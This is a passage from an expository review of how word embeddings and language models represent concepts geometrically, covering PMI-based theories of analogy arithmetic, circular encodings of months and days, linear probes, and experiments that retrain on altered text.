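$$u_c\cdot(v_{\text{king}}-v_{\text{man}}+v_{\text{woman}}-v_{\text{queen}})=0$$

The vector in brackets is perpendicular to every neighbor vector. If the neighbor vectors span the space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so king minus man plus woman equals queen. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) shows that the argument also works in reverse, so when the fit is exact, the offsets are equal if and only if the ratios are equal.

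This condition makes precise the suggestion by Finley and colleagues that a few pronouns separate *king* from *queen* and *actor* from *actress*. For both pairs, the ratio would be near 1 for almost the whole vocabulary and far from 1 for the same few words. But we still need to explain why text should satisfy the condition even roughly, and why a rough match is good enough.

### Averaging out the errors

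Arora and colleagues mainly address the roughness. They model text as generated by a point that moves slowly through a *d*-dimensional space, whose position *z* represents the current subject. Every word *w* has a fixed vector *v* in the same space, and the probability that *w* comes next is proportional to exp(*z*·*v*). Neighboring words are generated from almost the same position, so words with similar vectors tend to appear together.

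If the word vectors point evenly in all directions, the sum of exp(*z*·*v*) over the vocabulary is nearly the same number *Z* wherever the point happens to be. Averaging over all positions then gives

$$\log p(w)\approx\frac{\lVert v_w\rVert^2}{2d}-\log Z,\qquad \log p(w,c)\approx\frac{\lVert v_w+v_c\rVert^2}{2d}-2\log Z$$

Subtracting log *p*(*w*) and log *p*(*c*) from log *p*(*w*,*c*) leaves PMI(*w*,*c*) ≈ *v*·*v*′/*d*, where *v* and *v*′ are the two words' vectors. So short vectors can reproduce the PMI table of a text written in this way, without Levy and Goldberg's assumption of unlimited dimensions.

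The approximation is still loose. When Arora and colleagues fitted vectors to PMI values from about three billion words of Wikipedia, the average error was 17%. Checking an analogy involves six dot products, and they point out that the gap between the right answer and the runner-up is usually smaller than the error, which could in principle make the arithmetic pick the wrong word.

Their explanation for why it doesn't is that the errors average out. For a relation that obeys the ratio condition apart from noise, every word in the vocabulary supplies one equation about the offset:

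$$\frac{1}{d}\,v_c\cdot(v_{\text{king}}-v_{\text{queen}})=\log\frac{p(c\mid \text{king})}{p(c\mid \text{queen})}+\text{error}$$

The offset has only *d* unknown entries, one for each dimension of the word vectors, so finding it is like fitting a line to thousands of noisy points. If the errors are unrelated to the main directions of the word vectors, the relative error is multiplied by about √(*d*/*n*), where *n* is the number of words in the vocabulary. With 300 dimensions and a vocabulary of 68,430 words, it would be about 15 times smaller. This would explain why compressed vectors can do better on analogies than the full co-occurrence table.

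The assumption that directions are evenly spread has drawn the most criticism. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite experiments by David Mimno and Laure Thompson in which skip-gram vectors were not evenly spread. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) add in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* that a perfectly even spread would make all *d* main components of the PMI table equally strong, but in real text their strengths vary widely.

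The averaging argument still holds if the directions are somewhat uneven in strength, as long as none is far weaker than the rest. In Arora and colleagues' vectors, the weakest direction had a strength of 11, compared with a typical strength of 34.3, and skip-gram vectors had a similar ratio. The bigger limitation is that Arora and colleagues assume the ratio condition. Nothing about a wandering point makes *king* and *queen* differ in the same way as *man* and *woman*. So the theory may explain how a regularity in the text survives compression, but it does not explain why the text has that regularity.

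### Paraphrases and their error terms

In 2017 Alex Gittens, Dimitris Achlioptas and Michael Mahoney started instead from sums of vectors. In their account, a word paraphrases a set of words if it has the same neighbors, in the same proportions, as the set does when all its members appear together. If *king* paraphrases *man* and *royal* together, its vector should be close to the sum of theirs. Their proof assumed that every word is equally common, but real word frequencies vary widely.

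Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, dropped this requirement and kept track of the errors. In their version, "man is to king as woman is to queen" means that *man* and *queen* together paraphrase *woman* and *king* together. For each neighbor *c*, the PMI values then satisfy

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{queen},c)=\mathrm{PMI}(\text{king},c)-\mathrm{PMI}(\text{man},c)+\mathrm{PMI}(\text{woman},c)+\rho+(\sigma-\sigma^*)-(\tau-\tau^*)$$

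with these error terms:

- ρ is the logarithm of *p*(*c*|queen, man) divided by *p*(*c*|king, woman). It is zero when *c* is equally likely near either pair.
- σ is the logarithm of *p*(king, woman|*c*) divided by *p*(king|*c*) *p*(woman|*c*). It is zero when *king* and *woman* occur independently of each other in the neighborhood of *c*. The same quantity for *queen* and *man* is σ*.
- τ is the logarithm of *p*(king, woman) divided by *p*(king) *p*(woman), which is zero when the two words are independent in the text as a whole. The same quantity for *queen* and *man* is τ*.

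The independence errors can cancel even if each one is large. If *king* and *woman* are associated about as strongly as *queen* and *man*, σ cancels σ* and τ cancels τ*. The constant log *k* cancels too, because the analogy adds as many words as it subtracts. Since the equation concerns the PMI table itself, it fits the finding that untrained vectors of word counts can solve analogies about as well as skip-gram.

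However, the equation is true of any four words whose probabilities aren't zero. It would still hold with *banana* in place of *queen*, but the errors would presumably be larger. The argument therefore depends on showing that the errors are small for real analogies and large for false ones. Allen and Hospedales illustrate this with *king* and *queen* in one small corpus, where the total error was smallest for *queen*. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that this is not systematic evidence. Fournier and Dunbar go further and argue that the required paraphrases do not hold in real text. A direct check is difficult because ρ depends on how often three particular words fall within the same window, which is very rare for most analogies.

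### Distances from pair counts

Ethayarajh and colleagues wanted a condition that researchers could check by counting pairs. Opposite sides of a parallelogram are equally long, so they looked for the statistic that corresponds to the distance between two word vectors. They call it co-occurrence shifted PMI:

$$\mathrm{csPMI}(x,y)=\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)+\log p(x,y)$$

Under their assumptions, the squared distance between two words' vectors falls linearly as the words' csPMI rises. An exact parallelogram then requires *king* and *queen* to have the same csPMI as *man* and *woman*, and *king* and *man* the same as *queen* and *woman*. The four vectors must also lie in one plane. Allen and Hospedales criticized an early version of the proof because equal opposite sides don't guarantee a parallelogram in more than two dimensions.

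The assumptions are demanding. The vectors must reproduce the PMI table exactly, every word must have the same chance of appearing near another copy of itself, and each word's two vectors must be identical apart from a common scale. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer partial support for the second assumption. Among words that ever appear near themselves, they report a correlation of 0.825 between a word's frequency and how often it does so. In skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, squared distance and negative csPMI had a correlation of 0.502, so each explains only about a quarter of the variance in the other.

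Across the 14 categories of the Google analogy set, the arithmetic was less accurate in categories where csPMI varied more from pair to pair, with a correlation of −0.70.

| Relation | Variance of csPMI | Median co-occurrences per pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of well-known countries | 0.345 | 3,436.5 | 95.4% |
| Plural nouns | 0.590 | 342.5 | 87.7% |
| Past tenses | 1.022 | 444 | 65.1% |
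| Cities and their states | 2.979 | 4,483 | 74.4% |
| Currencies | 4.008 | 19 | 9.2% |

The overall trend is in the predicted direction, but frequency complicates it. A currency typically co-occurs with its country only 19 times, so the csPMI estimates are noisy and training fits those pairs poorly. Either problem could produce low accuracy even if the underlying relation were regular. Cities and states also have higher accuracy than past tenses despite a much larger variance. Testing whether four words lie in one plane requires their full rows, so pair counts alone cannot show whether an analogy holds.

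### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues derive the ratio condition by assuming that each word can be represented as a list of *d* two-valued attributes, such as masculine or feminine, royal or not royal, and noun or adjective. They take the idea from psychological experiments that describe words by lists of features.

Let *M*(*i*,*j*) be how often words *i* and *j* appear together, divided by how often they would do so by chance, so that PMI is log *M*. Each attribute contributes one factor to *M*, and no attribute affects the factor of another:

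$$M(i,j)=\prod_{k=1}^{d}P^{(k)}(i,j)\qquad\text{so}\qquad \log M(i,j)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\log P^{(k)}(i,j)$$

When both values of an attribute are equally common, the factor is 1 + *s* for two words that agree on the attribute and 1 − *s* for two that differ. The strength *s* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the attribute affects which words appear together. If one value is rarer, let *q* be its frequency divided by the more common value's. The factor is then 1 + *s* for two words with the rarer value, 1 + *q*²*s* for two with the more common value, and 1 − *qs* for two that differ. These choices keep the average factor at 1, so each word still has the right overall frequency.

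Consider a language with only four words and two attributes. Let gender have a strength of 0.5, so its factor is 1.5 for the same gender and 0.5 for different genders. Let royalty have a strength of 0.8, with factors of 1.8 and 0.2. *King* and *man* share a gender but not royalty, so their entry is 1.5 × 0.2, or 0.3. *King* with itself gets 1.5 × 1.8, or 2.7. This is the whole table *M*, along with the result of the arithmetic:

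| Row of *M* | king | man | queen | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| man | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| woman | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| king − man + woman | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| queen | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

The arithmetic fails, and the computed row is in fact closer to king's than to queen's. The same calculation on the logarithms works:

| Row of log *M* | king | man | queen | woman |
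|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.99 | −1.20 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| man | −1.20 | 0.99 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| woman | −2.30 | −0.11 | −1.20 | 0.99 |
| king − man + woman | −0.11 | −2.30 | 0.99 | −1.20 |
| queen | −0.11 | −2.30 | 0.99 | −1.20 |

The match doesn't depend on rounding. Adding and subtracting logarithms means multiplying and dividing the original entries, and in the first column 2.7 ÷ 0.3 × 0.1 is exactly 0.9.

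In *M*, the effect of royalty depends on gender. In the *king* column, going from *man* to *king* adds 2.4 to the entry (0.3 to 2.7), while going from *woman* to *queen* adds only 0.8 (0.1 to 0.9). Both steps multiply the entry by nine, so in log *M* both add log 9. The ratio condition holds for the same reason. Dividing king's entry by queen's cancels the royalty factor and leaves the ratio of the gender factors, which equals man's entry divided by woman's.

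### How many dimensions the parallelogram needs

An embedding keeps only the table's strongest components. Each component is a pattern of values across the words, and the components are ranked by how much of the table each accounts for. The four-word table *M* has four components. One gives every word the same value and has strength 4. The royalty pattern has strength 3.2, and the gender pattern has strength 2. The last, with strength 1.6, is the product of the royalty and gender patterns, so it is positive for *king* and *woman* and negative for *man* and *queen*.

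With two dimensions, the embedding keeps only the constant and royalty, so *king* and *queen* have the same vector. With three, the vectors are

- *king* (1, 0.89, 0.71)
- *man* (1, −0.89, 0.71)
- *queen* (1, 0.89, −0.71)
- *woman* (1, −0.89, −0.71)

and king minus man plus woman is exactly queen. A fourth dimension adds 0.63 to *king* and *woman* and −0.63 to *man* and *queen*. The embedding now reproduces *M* perfectly, but the arithmetic gives 1.90 in the new dimension where *queen* has −0.63. A more accurate copy of the table has spoiled the analogy.

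In a larger vocabulary, an embedding of *M* can include the disturbance from these product patterns before it includes some of the attributes. For example, two attributes with *s* of 0.9 and 0.8 have a product of 0.72, which ranks above an attribute with a strength of 0.5. Taking the logarithm removes the problem, because log *M* has no product patterns. With eight attributes and 256 words, *M* can have 256 components and log *M* at most nine. Once the embedding of log *M* includes every attribute, all the parallelograms are exact, however much the attributes differ in strength.

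Korchinski and colleagues compared embeddings of *M* and log *M* on Wikipedia, using 10,000 words and the Google analogy questions. They added 0.01 to every entry before taking logarithms, to avoid logarithms of zero. Accuracy rose as they kept more components, though with log *M* it leveled off at high dimensions. Embeddings of log *M* did better than embeddings of *M*, as the model predicts, but a similar curve could have other causes.

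The model also works when the table is imperfect. In one simulation with 12 attributes, the researchers deleted 85% of the possible words and added random noise, and analogies still worked very well once the embedding had 12 dimensions. When log *M* is noisy, accuracy eventually falls as more dimensions are added, because the later components contain only noise. In theory, the parallelograms should remain even if all direct co-occurrences between related words, such as *king* and *queen*, are removed. Experiments on altered text can test this prediction.

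Real words fit the scheme only loosely. *Bank* would need different attributes for its different senses, and most words have no gender. Korchinski and colleagues handle missing attributes by adding a neutral third value, which leaves the masculine-feminine contrast intact. However, some attributes belong to hierarchies, and others, such as the months, run in a circle. The researchers also did not assign attributes to actual words and test whether each contributes an independent factor. The model reproduces several known patterns with few assumptions, so it is a plausible but not yet confirmed account of the ratio condition.

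### Which components training learns first

Skip-gram approximates the PMI table, but not every approximation produces vectors that solve analogies well. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) compares 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words, made from two billion words of Wikipedia. Word2vec scored 68.0% on the Google analogies, while vectors from the closest 200-dimensional fit to the PMI table, with every entry weighted equally, scored 8.4%. The huge negative values of word pairs that rarely or never occur together mostly determine that fit. Setting all negative values to zero before fitting raised the score to 50.6%.

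To find out what word2vec does instead, they simplified it until they could solve it exactly. They gave each word one vector instead of two, replaced the training formula with an approximation that is accurate for small dot products, and adjusted the weights so that every word pair counts equally. The simplified training factorizes a different table, whose entries are

$$M^{*}_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

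where *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability of the two words appearing together and *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ is what chance would give. Like PMI, an entry is zero for a pair that co-occurs at the chance rate. For a pair that appears together eight times as often as chance it is 1.56, compared with a PMI of 2.08. But for a pair that never appears together it is −2 rather than minus infinity. Factorizing this table directly gave 66.3% on the analogies, close to word2vec, and the main components were also very similar.

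An embedding with one vector per word cannot reproduce components of negative strength. Real PMI tables have such components, so Allen and Hospedales object to the same assumption in the work of Arora and colleagues. In the table that Karkada and colleagues studied, more than half of the 10,000 components were negative. But a 200-dimensional embedding keeps only the 200 strongest positive components, so being unable to reproduce negative ones does not affect it.

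Starting from very small random vectors, the simplified model learns these components one at a time, strongest first. Each stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly to its final size. For a component of strength λ that starts at size *a*, the time this takes is about

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\log\frac{\lambda}{a}$$

so a component half as strong takes roughly twice as long. A large model stopped early therefore has nearly the same vectors as a smaller model trained to the end.

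The first component that word2vec learned from Wikipedia was closest to names such as *jones*, *scott* and *gary*, the second to words about government, and the third to words about places, all broad topics of the encyclopedia. By the hundredth component, the nearest words (*il*, *northern*, *di*, *worker*) no longer had an obvious theme. Word2vec learns its components with a little more overlap in time than the simplified model does. The order in which components are learned depends on how training weights the errors, and *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a related model of next-word prediction in which a different weighting makes all the components emerge at once.

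Karkada and colleagues found that offsets such as *went* minus *going* lie mostly along a handful of the stronger components rather than a single one, and that several of these components are connected with history or change over time. When they compared about 30 offsets from one relation, the offsets behaved like one shared vector plus random noise. As the model learned more components, the shared part at first grew faster than the noise, but later the noise caught up. Relations with a higher peak ratio of shared part to noise tended to have higher analogy scores.

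Accuracy doesn't always fall as the noise grows, because extra dimensions also move words farther apart. *Tokyo* may remain the nearest word to *Japan* plus *Paris* minus *France* even though the computed point is farther from it. Accuracy can therefore stay level while the offsets become less parallel, which is another reason to measure the offsets directly.

### What training leaves open

Doubling one axis of the word vectors and halving it in the neighbor vectors, which leaves the skip-gram formula unchanged, is one case of a wider freedom. Any invertible linear map *A*, meaning any combination of stretching, rotating and slanting the space that can be undone, works in the same way if the neighbor vectors get the compensating map:

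$$(A\,v_w)\cdot\big((A^{-1})^{\mathsf T}u_c\big)=v_w\cdot u_c$$

Multiplying every word vector by the same matrix *A* preserves parallelograms, because if king minus man plus woman equals queen, then *A* times the left side equals *A* times the right side. It generally changes angles and lengths.

Rescaling one coordinate of the three-dimensional vectors from the four-word language can change which word is nearest to *king*. King's cosine similarity is initially 0.57 with *queen* and 0.30 with *man*, so *queen* is its nearest neighbor. Doubling the last coordinate of every word vector and halving it in every neighbor vector lowers the cosine with *queen* to −0.05 and raises the cosine with *man* to 0.58, which makes *man* the nearest neighbor. The text and its statistics are the same, and king minus man plus woman is still exactly queen.

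Real offsets are only roughly equal, so the choice of *A* can also change their cosines and the results of an analogy test. The average cosine of about 0.3 that Fournier and colleagues measured for inflections is therefore specific to a particular embedding, not a constant of English. Levy and Goldberg had the same freedom when they factorized tables directly. They could put the strength of each component entirely into the word vectors or split it equally between the word and context vectors without changing the dot products. Splitting it equally worked much better on tests of meaning, but they knew of no theoretical reason why.

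Extra conditions restrict which maps leave the formula unchanged. If each word has only one vector, as in the simplified model of Karkada and colleagues, only rotations and reflections leave it unchanged, and these preserve every angle. Ethayarajh and colleagues need a similar condition because their theorem is about distances, but their proof of the ratio condition works without it. An individual entry of a vector has no meaning by itself in any of these cases, because a rotation mixes the entries.

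### From parallel offsets back to the text

Parallel offsets are evidence that word pairs differ in the same way along the strong components that training kept, but the pairs may still differ from each other in how they occur with rarer words. An embedding compresses PMI rows of 10,000 or more entries into a few hundred numbers, and Allen and Hospedales note that large differences between rows can disappear in the process. If the embedding fitted its PMI table perfectly, equal offsets would prove that the ratio condition holds for every word in the vocabulary.

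Under these assumptions, a shared offset indicates a shared statistical attribute, which is a property that multiplies the co-occurrences of any word that has it by about the same factors. Gender and verb tense can be such attributes. The same mathematics applies to properties that people wouldn't call concepts, such as British spelling or frequent appearance in sports reports, if they change a word's neighbors consistently enough.

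The theory also gives reasons why the arithmetic fails for some relations. No attribute that separates *sofa* from *couch* also separates *clean* from *dirty*, or even other pairs of synonyms. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect trouble with "open is to closed as high is to low" because each of these words has several senses, which are all mixed together in its counts. If attributes were fully independent and there were no noise, the offsets would be exactly parallel, but they are far from that even for inflections, where the evidence is best. Independent attributes can account for the part that the offsets share. The rest reflects noise, compression and the many ways one attribute's effect depends on another.

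## Concepts that lie on curves

In the attribute model, each two-valued attribute adds one direction to the embedding. The time of year doesn't fit this model because it has many values, and December comes just before January, but a straight line would put them at opposite ends.

In word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, the months lie roughly on a circle, and analogy arithmetic fails there. Suppose January is at the rightmost point and the other months follow at steps of 30 degrees. The step from January to February is exactly opposite to the step from July to August, so the arithmetic gives June instead of August for "January is to February as July is to what?"

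### Why the months form a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle to a regularity in text. How often two months appear together, compared with chance, depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. March and May, for example, should have about the same entry in the co-occurrence table as September and November. This is called translation symmetry because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount leaves the entry unchanged. In 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, the entries fall roughly exponentially as the gap grows.

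An embedding keeps the strongest components of this table, and translation symmetry makes those components waves. Number the months from 0 to 11, and give month *m* the value cos(30°*km*), so that the wave completes *k* cycles a year. Let *C*(*d*) be the entry for two months that are *d* months apart. Multiplying month *m*'s row by the wave adds up the contributions of all twelve months. The two months at distance *d*, one on either side, contribute

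$$C(d)\big[\cos(30^\circ k(m+d))+\cos(30^\circ k(m-d))\big]=2\,C(d)\cos(30^\circ kd)\,\cos(30^\circ km)$$

The last factor is the wave's own value at month *m*, and the rest doesn't depend on *m*. Since this is true at every distance, the table stretches or shrinks the wave without changing its shape, which is what makes it a component. The total stretch is its strength:

$$\lambda_k=C(0)+2\sum_{d=1}^{5}C(d)\cos(30^\circ kd)+C(6)\cos(180^\circ k)$$

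Suppose the entry is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of separation. The wave with one cycle a year then has a strength of 1.98, and the wave with two cycles has 0.98. The faster waves have strengths of 0.61, 0.42, 0.36 and 0.33. The slowest wave is strongest because it has similar values in neighboring months, which also have the largest entries, so their contributions add up. The fastest wave alternates between 1 and −1, so the contributions of adjacent months work against each other. (A constant pattern is stronger than any wave, but it disappears when researchers subtract the months' average vector.)

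Every wave except the fastest comes as a cosine and a sine of equal strength. The first two components therefore place month *m* at (cos 30°*m*, sin 30°*m*), so the months lie on a circle. The next wave repeats every six months. As a third dimension, it can raise January and July and lower April and October, which bends the circle into a saddle.

The Wikipedia embeddings have this shape, except that May is out of place because it is also a verb. Karkada and colleagues left May out when they computed the components. They found the same circle in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. May stayed out of place in every layer when the prompt was only the name of a month, but it moved toward its place on the circle from layer to layer when the prompt began "The month of the year is".

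The symmetry can follow from a simpler assumption, that each seasonal word is most common at one time of year, as *ski* is in winter, and becomes less common away from that peak. If words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence of any two words depend only on the gap between their peaks. Because so many words are seasonal, the slow waves are strong across the vocabulary, and the circle remains even when researchers delete all the month pairs from the co-occurrence counts. In an extended model where words also have two-valued attributes, the seasonal waves and the attributes occupy perpendicular components, so one embedding can contain both circles and parallelograms.

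### Years and places

Historical years don't wrap around, so their waves need not complete a whole number of cycles. If co-occurrence falls exponentially with the gap between two years, the theory predicts a first wave with between half a cycle and one cycle over the whole period. The second has between one and one and a half. Plotted against each other, they trace an open, bent line, and the faster waves add ripples. With the period rescaled to run from −1 to 1, a wave of frequency *k* has the amplitude

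$$a=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}}$$

where σ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls with distance. The amplitude shrinks as *k* grows, so here too the slowest waves come first.

Both the Wikipedia embeddings and Gemma's hidden states for the years 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curve, with some departures. The Wikipedia curve has kinks at the two world wars because the large number of articles about those years breaks the symmetry. Gemma splits years into separate digits, which makes the hidden states for 1735, 1835 and 1935 similar. The theory correctly predicts the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute sizes, because it leaves out the table's negative components.

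For places, the evidence is more qualitative. Karkada and colleagues built a table for the 48 contiguous US states in which co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the states' centers, and chose its two constants by eye. The table's strongest components vary slowly across the map, much like those of word embeddings and Gemma's hidden states.

### Reading a straight line off a curve

A linear probe can recover a year or a latitude from a curved arrangement because waves can add up to a straight line. For *x* between −1 and 1,

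$$x=\frac{2}{\pi}\Big(\sin \pi x-\tfrac12\sin 2\pi x+\tfrac13\sin 3\pi x-\dots\Big)$$

The probe only has to find the weights. With *R* waves, it misses at most 6/(π²*R*), or about 0.61/*R*, of the variance in *x*, so doubling the number of waves roughly halves this error. On a two-dimensional map, halving the error takes about four times as many components.

The months show how misleading a good score could be. Suppose a probe has to predict the month's number, from 1 for January to 12 for December, and the months follow the theory exactly:

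| Fastest wave included | Components | Share of variance the probe accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle a year | 2 | 63% |
| 2 cycles | 4 | 79% |
| 3 cycles | 6 | 88% |
| 4 cycles | 8 | 93% |
| 5 cycles | 10 | 98% |
| 6 cycles | 11 | 100% |

The first row uses only the circle. Its probe predicts 5.5 for January and 7.5 for December, so the 63% score does not mean that the months lie roughly along a line from January to December. The last row would be 100% even if the months were numbered at random, because eleven components can fit any twelve numbers. With two components, a random numbering would average only 18%, so the circle does carry information about the order of the months.

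Karkada and colleagues tested this kind of readout on the word vectors for years from 1900 on. They repeatedly trained a probe on 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on 60 others. The training error fell at about the predicted rate as they added components. When the number of components equaled the number of training years, the training error reached zero but the test error rose sharply. A penalty on large weights removed this peak.

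Probes can therefore read dates, latitudes and longitudes from language models even if the layout is curved. To show that the layout is straight, a researcher would have to check that equal steps are parallel, for example that the step from 1900 to 1910 points in the same direction as the step from 1990 to 2000.

### Circles in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues asked whether language models use such circles. To distinguish a circle from a pair of ordinary directions, they called a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. A location might split into latitude and longitude, but a circle doesn't split this way, because a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions. Using sparse autoencoders, an unsupervised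 method, they found circles for days of the week and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

They then gave models 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 such as "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so having the circles isn't enough to calculate with them.

To test whether the two larger models use their circles, Engels and colleagues changed the hidden state for the starting day or month in these steps:

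1. Take the five main components of the hidden states and find the plane in which the days or months best fit a circle.
2. Move the hidden state to another day's point in that plane.
3. Set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts, so that no other trace of the original day remains.
4. Measure how far the model's preference shifts from the original answer to the one that fits the new day.

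In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a prompt about the new day. When the researchers moved the state to points all over the plane in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle. Position on the circle is thus enough to determine which day or month these models start from. But the experiment doesn't show that the models find the answer by moving around the circle.

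*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B, uses a different method. When asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does the addition at layer 18, in the hidden state of the prompt's last token. A circle of months doesn't reliably appear there until layers 22 to 25.

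The researchers took the part of the hidden state that encodes the sum in one prompt and copied it into another prompt. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer *February*. When they copied it from a question about months into an addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, if 114 counts as well as 14, and never gave a month. The sum lies on circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic, rather than every 12. So in this model the month circle identifies the starting month, and a general-purpose adder does the calculation.

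Researchers disagree about whether points between two days on the circle represent times between those days. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral, "very early on Monday" shifted the hidden state toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it toward Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but rejected that interpretation in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, but clock times moved the hidden state by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts.

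Gupta and colleagues also changed the hidden state for the day in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving it halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far outside the plane of the circle, along the difference between late and early times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. When they moved the state steadily around the circle at an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days.

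The days in this model therefore behave like seven separate states arranged in a ring. Days may be a special case, because ordinary text has few words for anything between Monday and Tuesday. In Wikipedia embeddings that treat each calendar date, such as "January 1", as one word, the 365 dates fill in the curve between the months.

### A code that depends on magnitude

A circle needs two directions instead of one. In some small networks, no set of separate directions is enough. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols. Each network had to hold the whole sequence in one hidden state before repeating it. Even the smallest networks repeated at least 95% of sequences without an error.

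The smallest networks stored the symbols at different magnitudes. As a simplified example, a network could store the digits 4, 7 and 2 as the single number 4.72. All three digits lie on the same line, and each digit's scale shows its position. No direction isolates the second digit, because any direction that picks it up also picks up the others. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, because recovering a symbol means peeling off the larger ones first.

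They tested three accounts by using each one to replace symbols in the hidden state and checking whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. In the first, each position has its own set of directions. In the second, each pair of neighboring symbols does. In the third, the researchers added the difference between the new symbol's vector and the old one's, scaled according to position. These are the shares of successful replacements, by the number of entries in the hidden state:

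| Account | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Directions for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Networks with enough room gave each position its own directions. The magnitude account also works in these larger networks, so a successful intervention doesn't rule out other descriptions of the same hidden state. The results show that training can produce a magnitude code when a network has little room. They come from small networks trained on one artificial task, so they don't show that large language models use magnitude in this way.

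### Whether a circle counts as linear

A common objection is that the circles are still linear. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah writes that the earlier definition of the linear representation hypothesis mixed up the claim that each feature has a single dimension with the claim that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature changes only its intensity. Olah considers the second claim much more important, and a circle can satisfy it. The circle lies in a flat plane, and each point on it defines its own direction, so a probe for "Tuesday" still works. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense and say that their title refers only to the first claim.

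Olah also suggested that if a model represented midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence that the circle is better understood as one two-dimensional feature than as several ordinary ones. Later results from Gupta and colleagues count against this for days of the week.

How much these cases damage the hypothesis depends on the version. In the 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith distinguished a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Smith later wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title. Circles that a model uses refute the strong form if a direction must be a single line, but not if it can be a plane or another low-dimensional subspace. The onion codes are a problem for the strong form either way, because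 scaling a symbol's vector changes the symbol's position in the sequence, not just its intensity.

All of this is consistent with the weak form, which requires only some concepts, such as gender or verb tense, to be linear. But allowing more dimensions makes any claim of linearity easier to satisfy. Twelve months always fit into eleven dimensions, whatever the model has learned, so the claim is informative only when the number of dimensions is small compared with the number of items. Lee and colleagues ask for a named model, layer, feature and dataset, and the number of dimensions belongs on that list.

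## Experiments that alter the training text

If a concept's geometry comes from its traces across the whole vocabulary, it should remain when a model is retrained without the sentences that mention the related words together. For example, if *king* − *man* + *woman* still gives *queen* after researchers delete every sentence containing both *king* and *queen* and retrain, those sentences weren't necessary for the result. Measurements on a finished embedding can't provide this kind of causal evidence.

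### Deleting the related pairs

Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, ran this test on 26 relations from the Google set and BATS, nearly all of them about meaning rather than grammar. Their main training text consisted of about 106 million sentences from the web. For each relation, they deleted every sentence containing one of its pairs, such as *Lisbon* and *Portugal*, and trained a new embedding on the rest. They mostly used CBOW, the variant of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbors.

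Deleting sentences also makes the words rarer, which could lower accuracy by itself. In a second version, Chiang and colleagues replaced each deleted sentence with two others from a reserve, one containing *Lisbon* and one containing *Portugal*. A stricter version deleted every sentence with any two words from the relation's list, so that *Lisbon* couldn't appear with *Spain* or *Madrid* either. Replacement made a large difference for some relations. For people and their occupations (*Plato*, *philosopher*), strict deletion cut accuracy from 45.1% to 12.0% without replacement, but only to 34.9% with it.

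These are the accuracies with replacement:

| Relation | Original text | Pairs deleted | Any two listed words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of well-known countries | 61.7% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
| Capitals worldwide | 49.4% | 32.7% | 33.6% |
| Currencies | 8.7% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Cities and their states | 14.1% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Male and female words | 91.1% | 82.0% | 72.9% |
| Nationality adjectives | 86.4% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
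| Average of these six | 51.9% | 43.9% | 42.7% |
| Average of 20 BATS relations | 18.3% | 16.4% | 16.0% |

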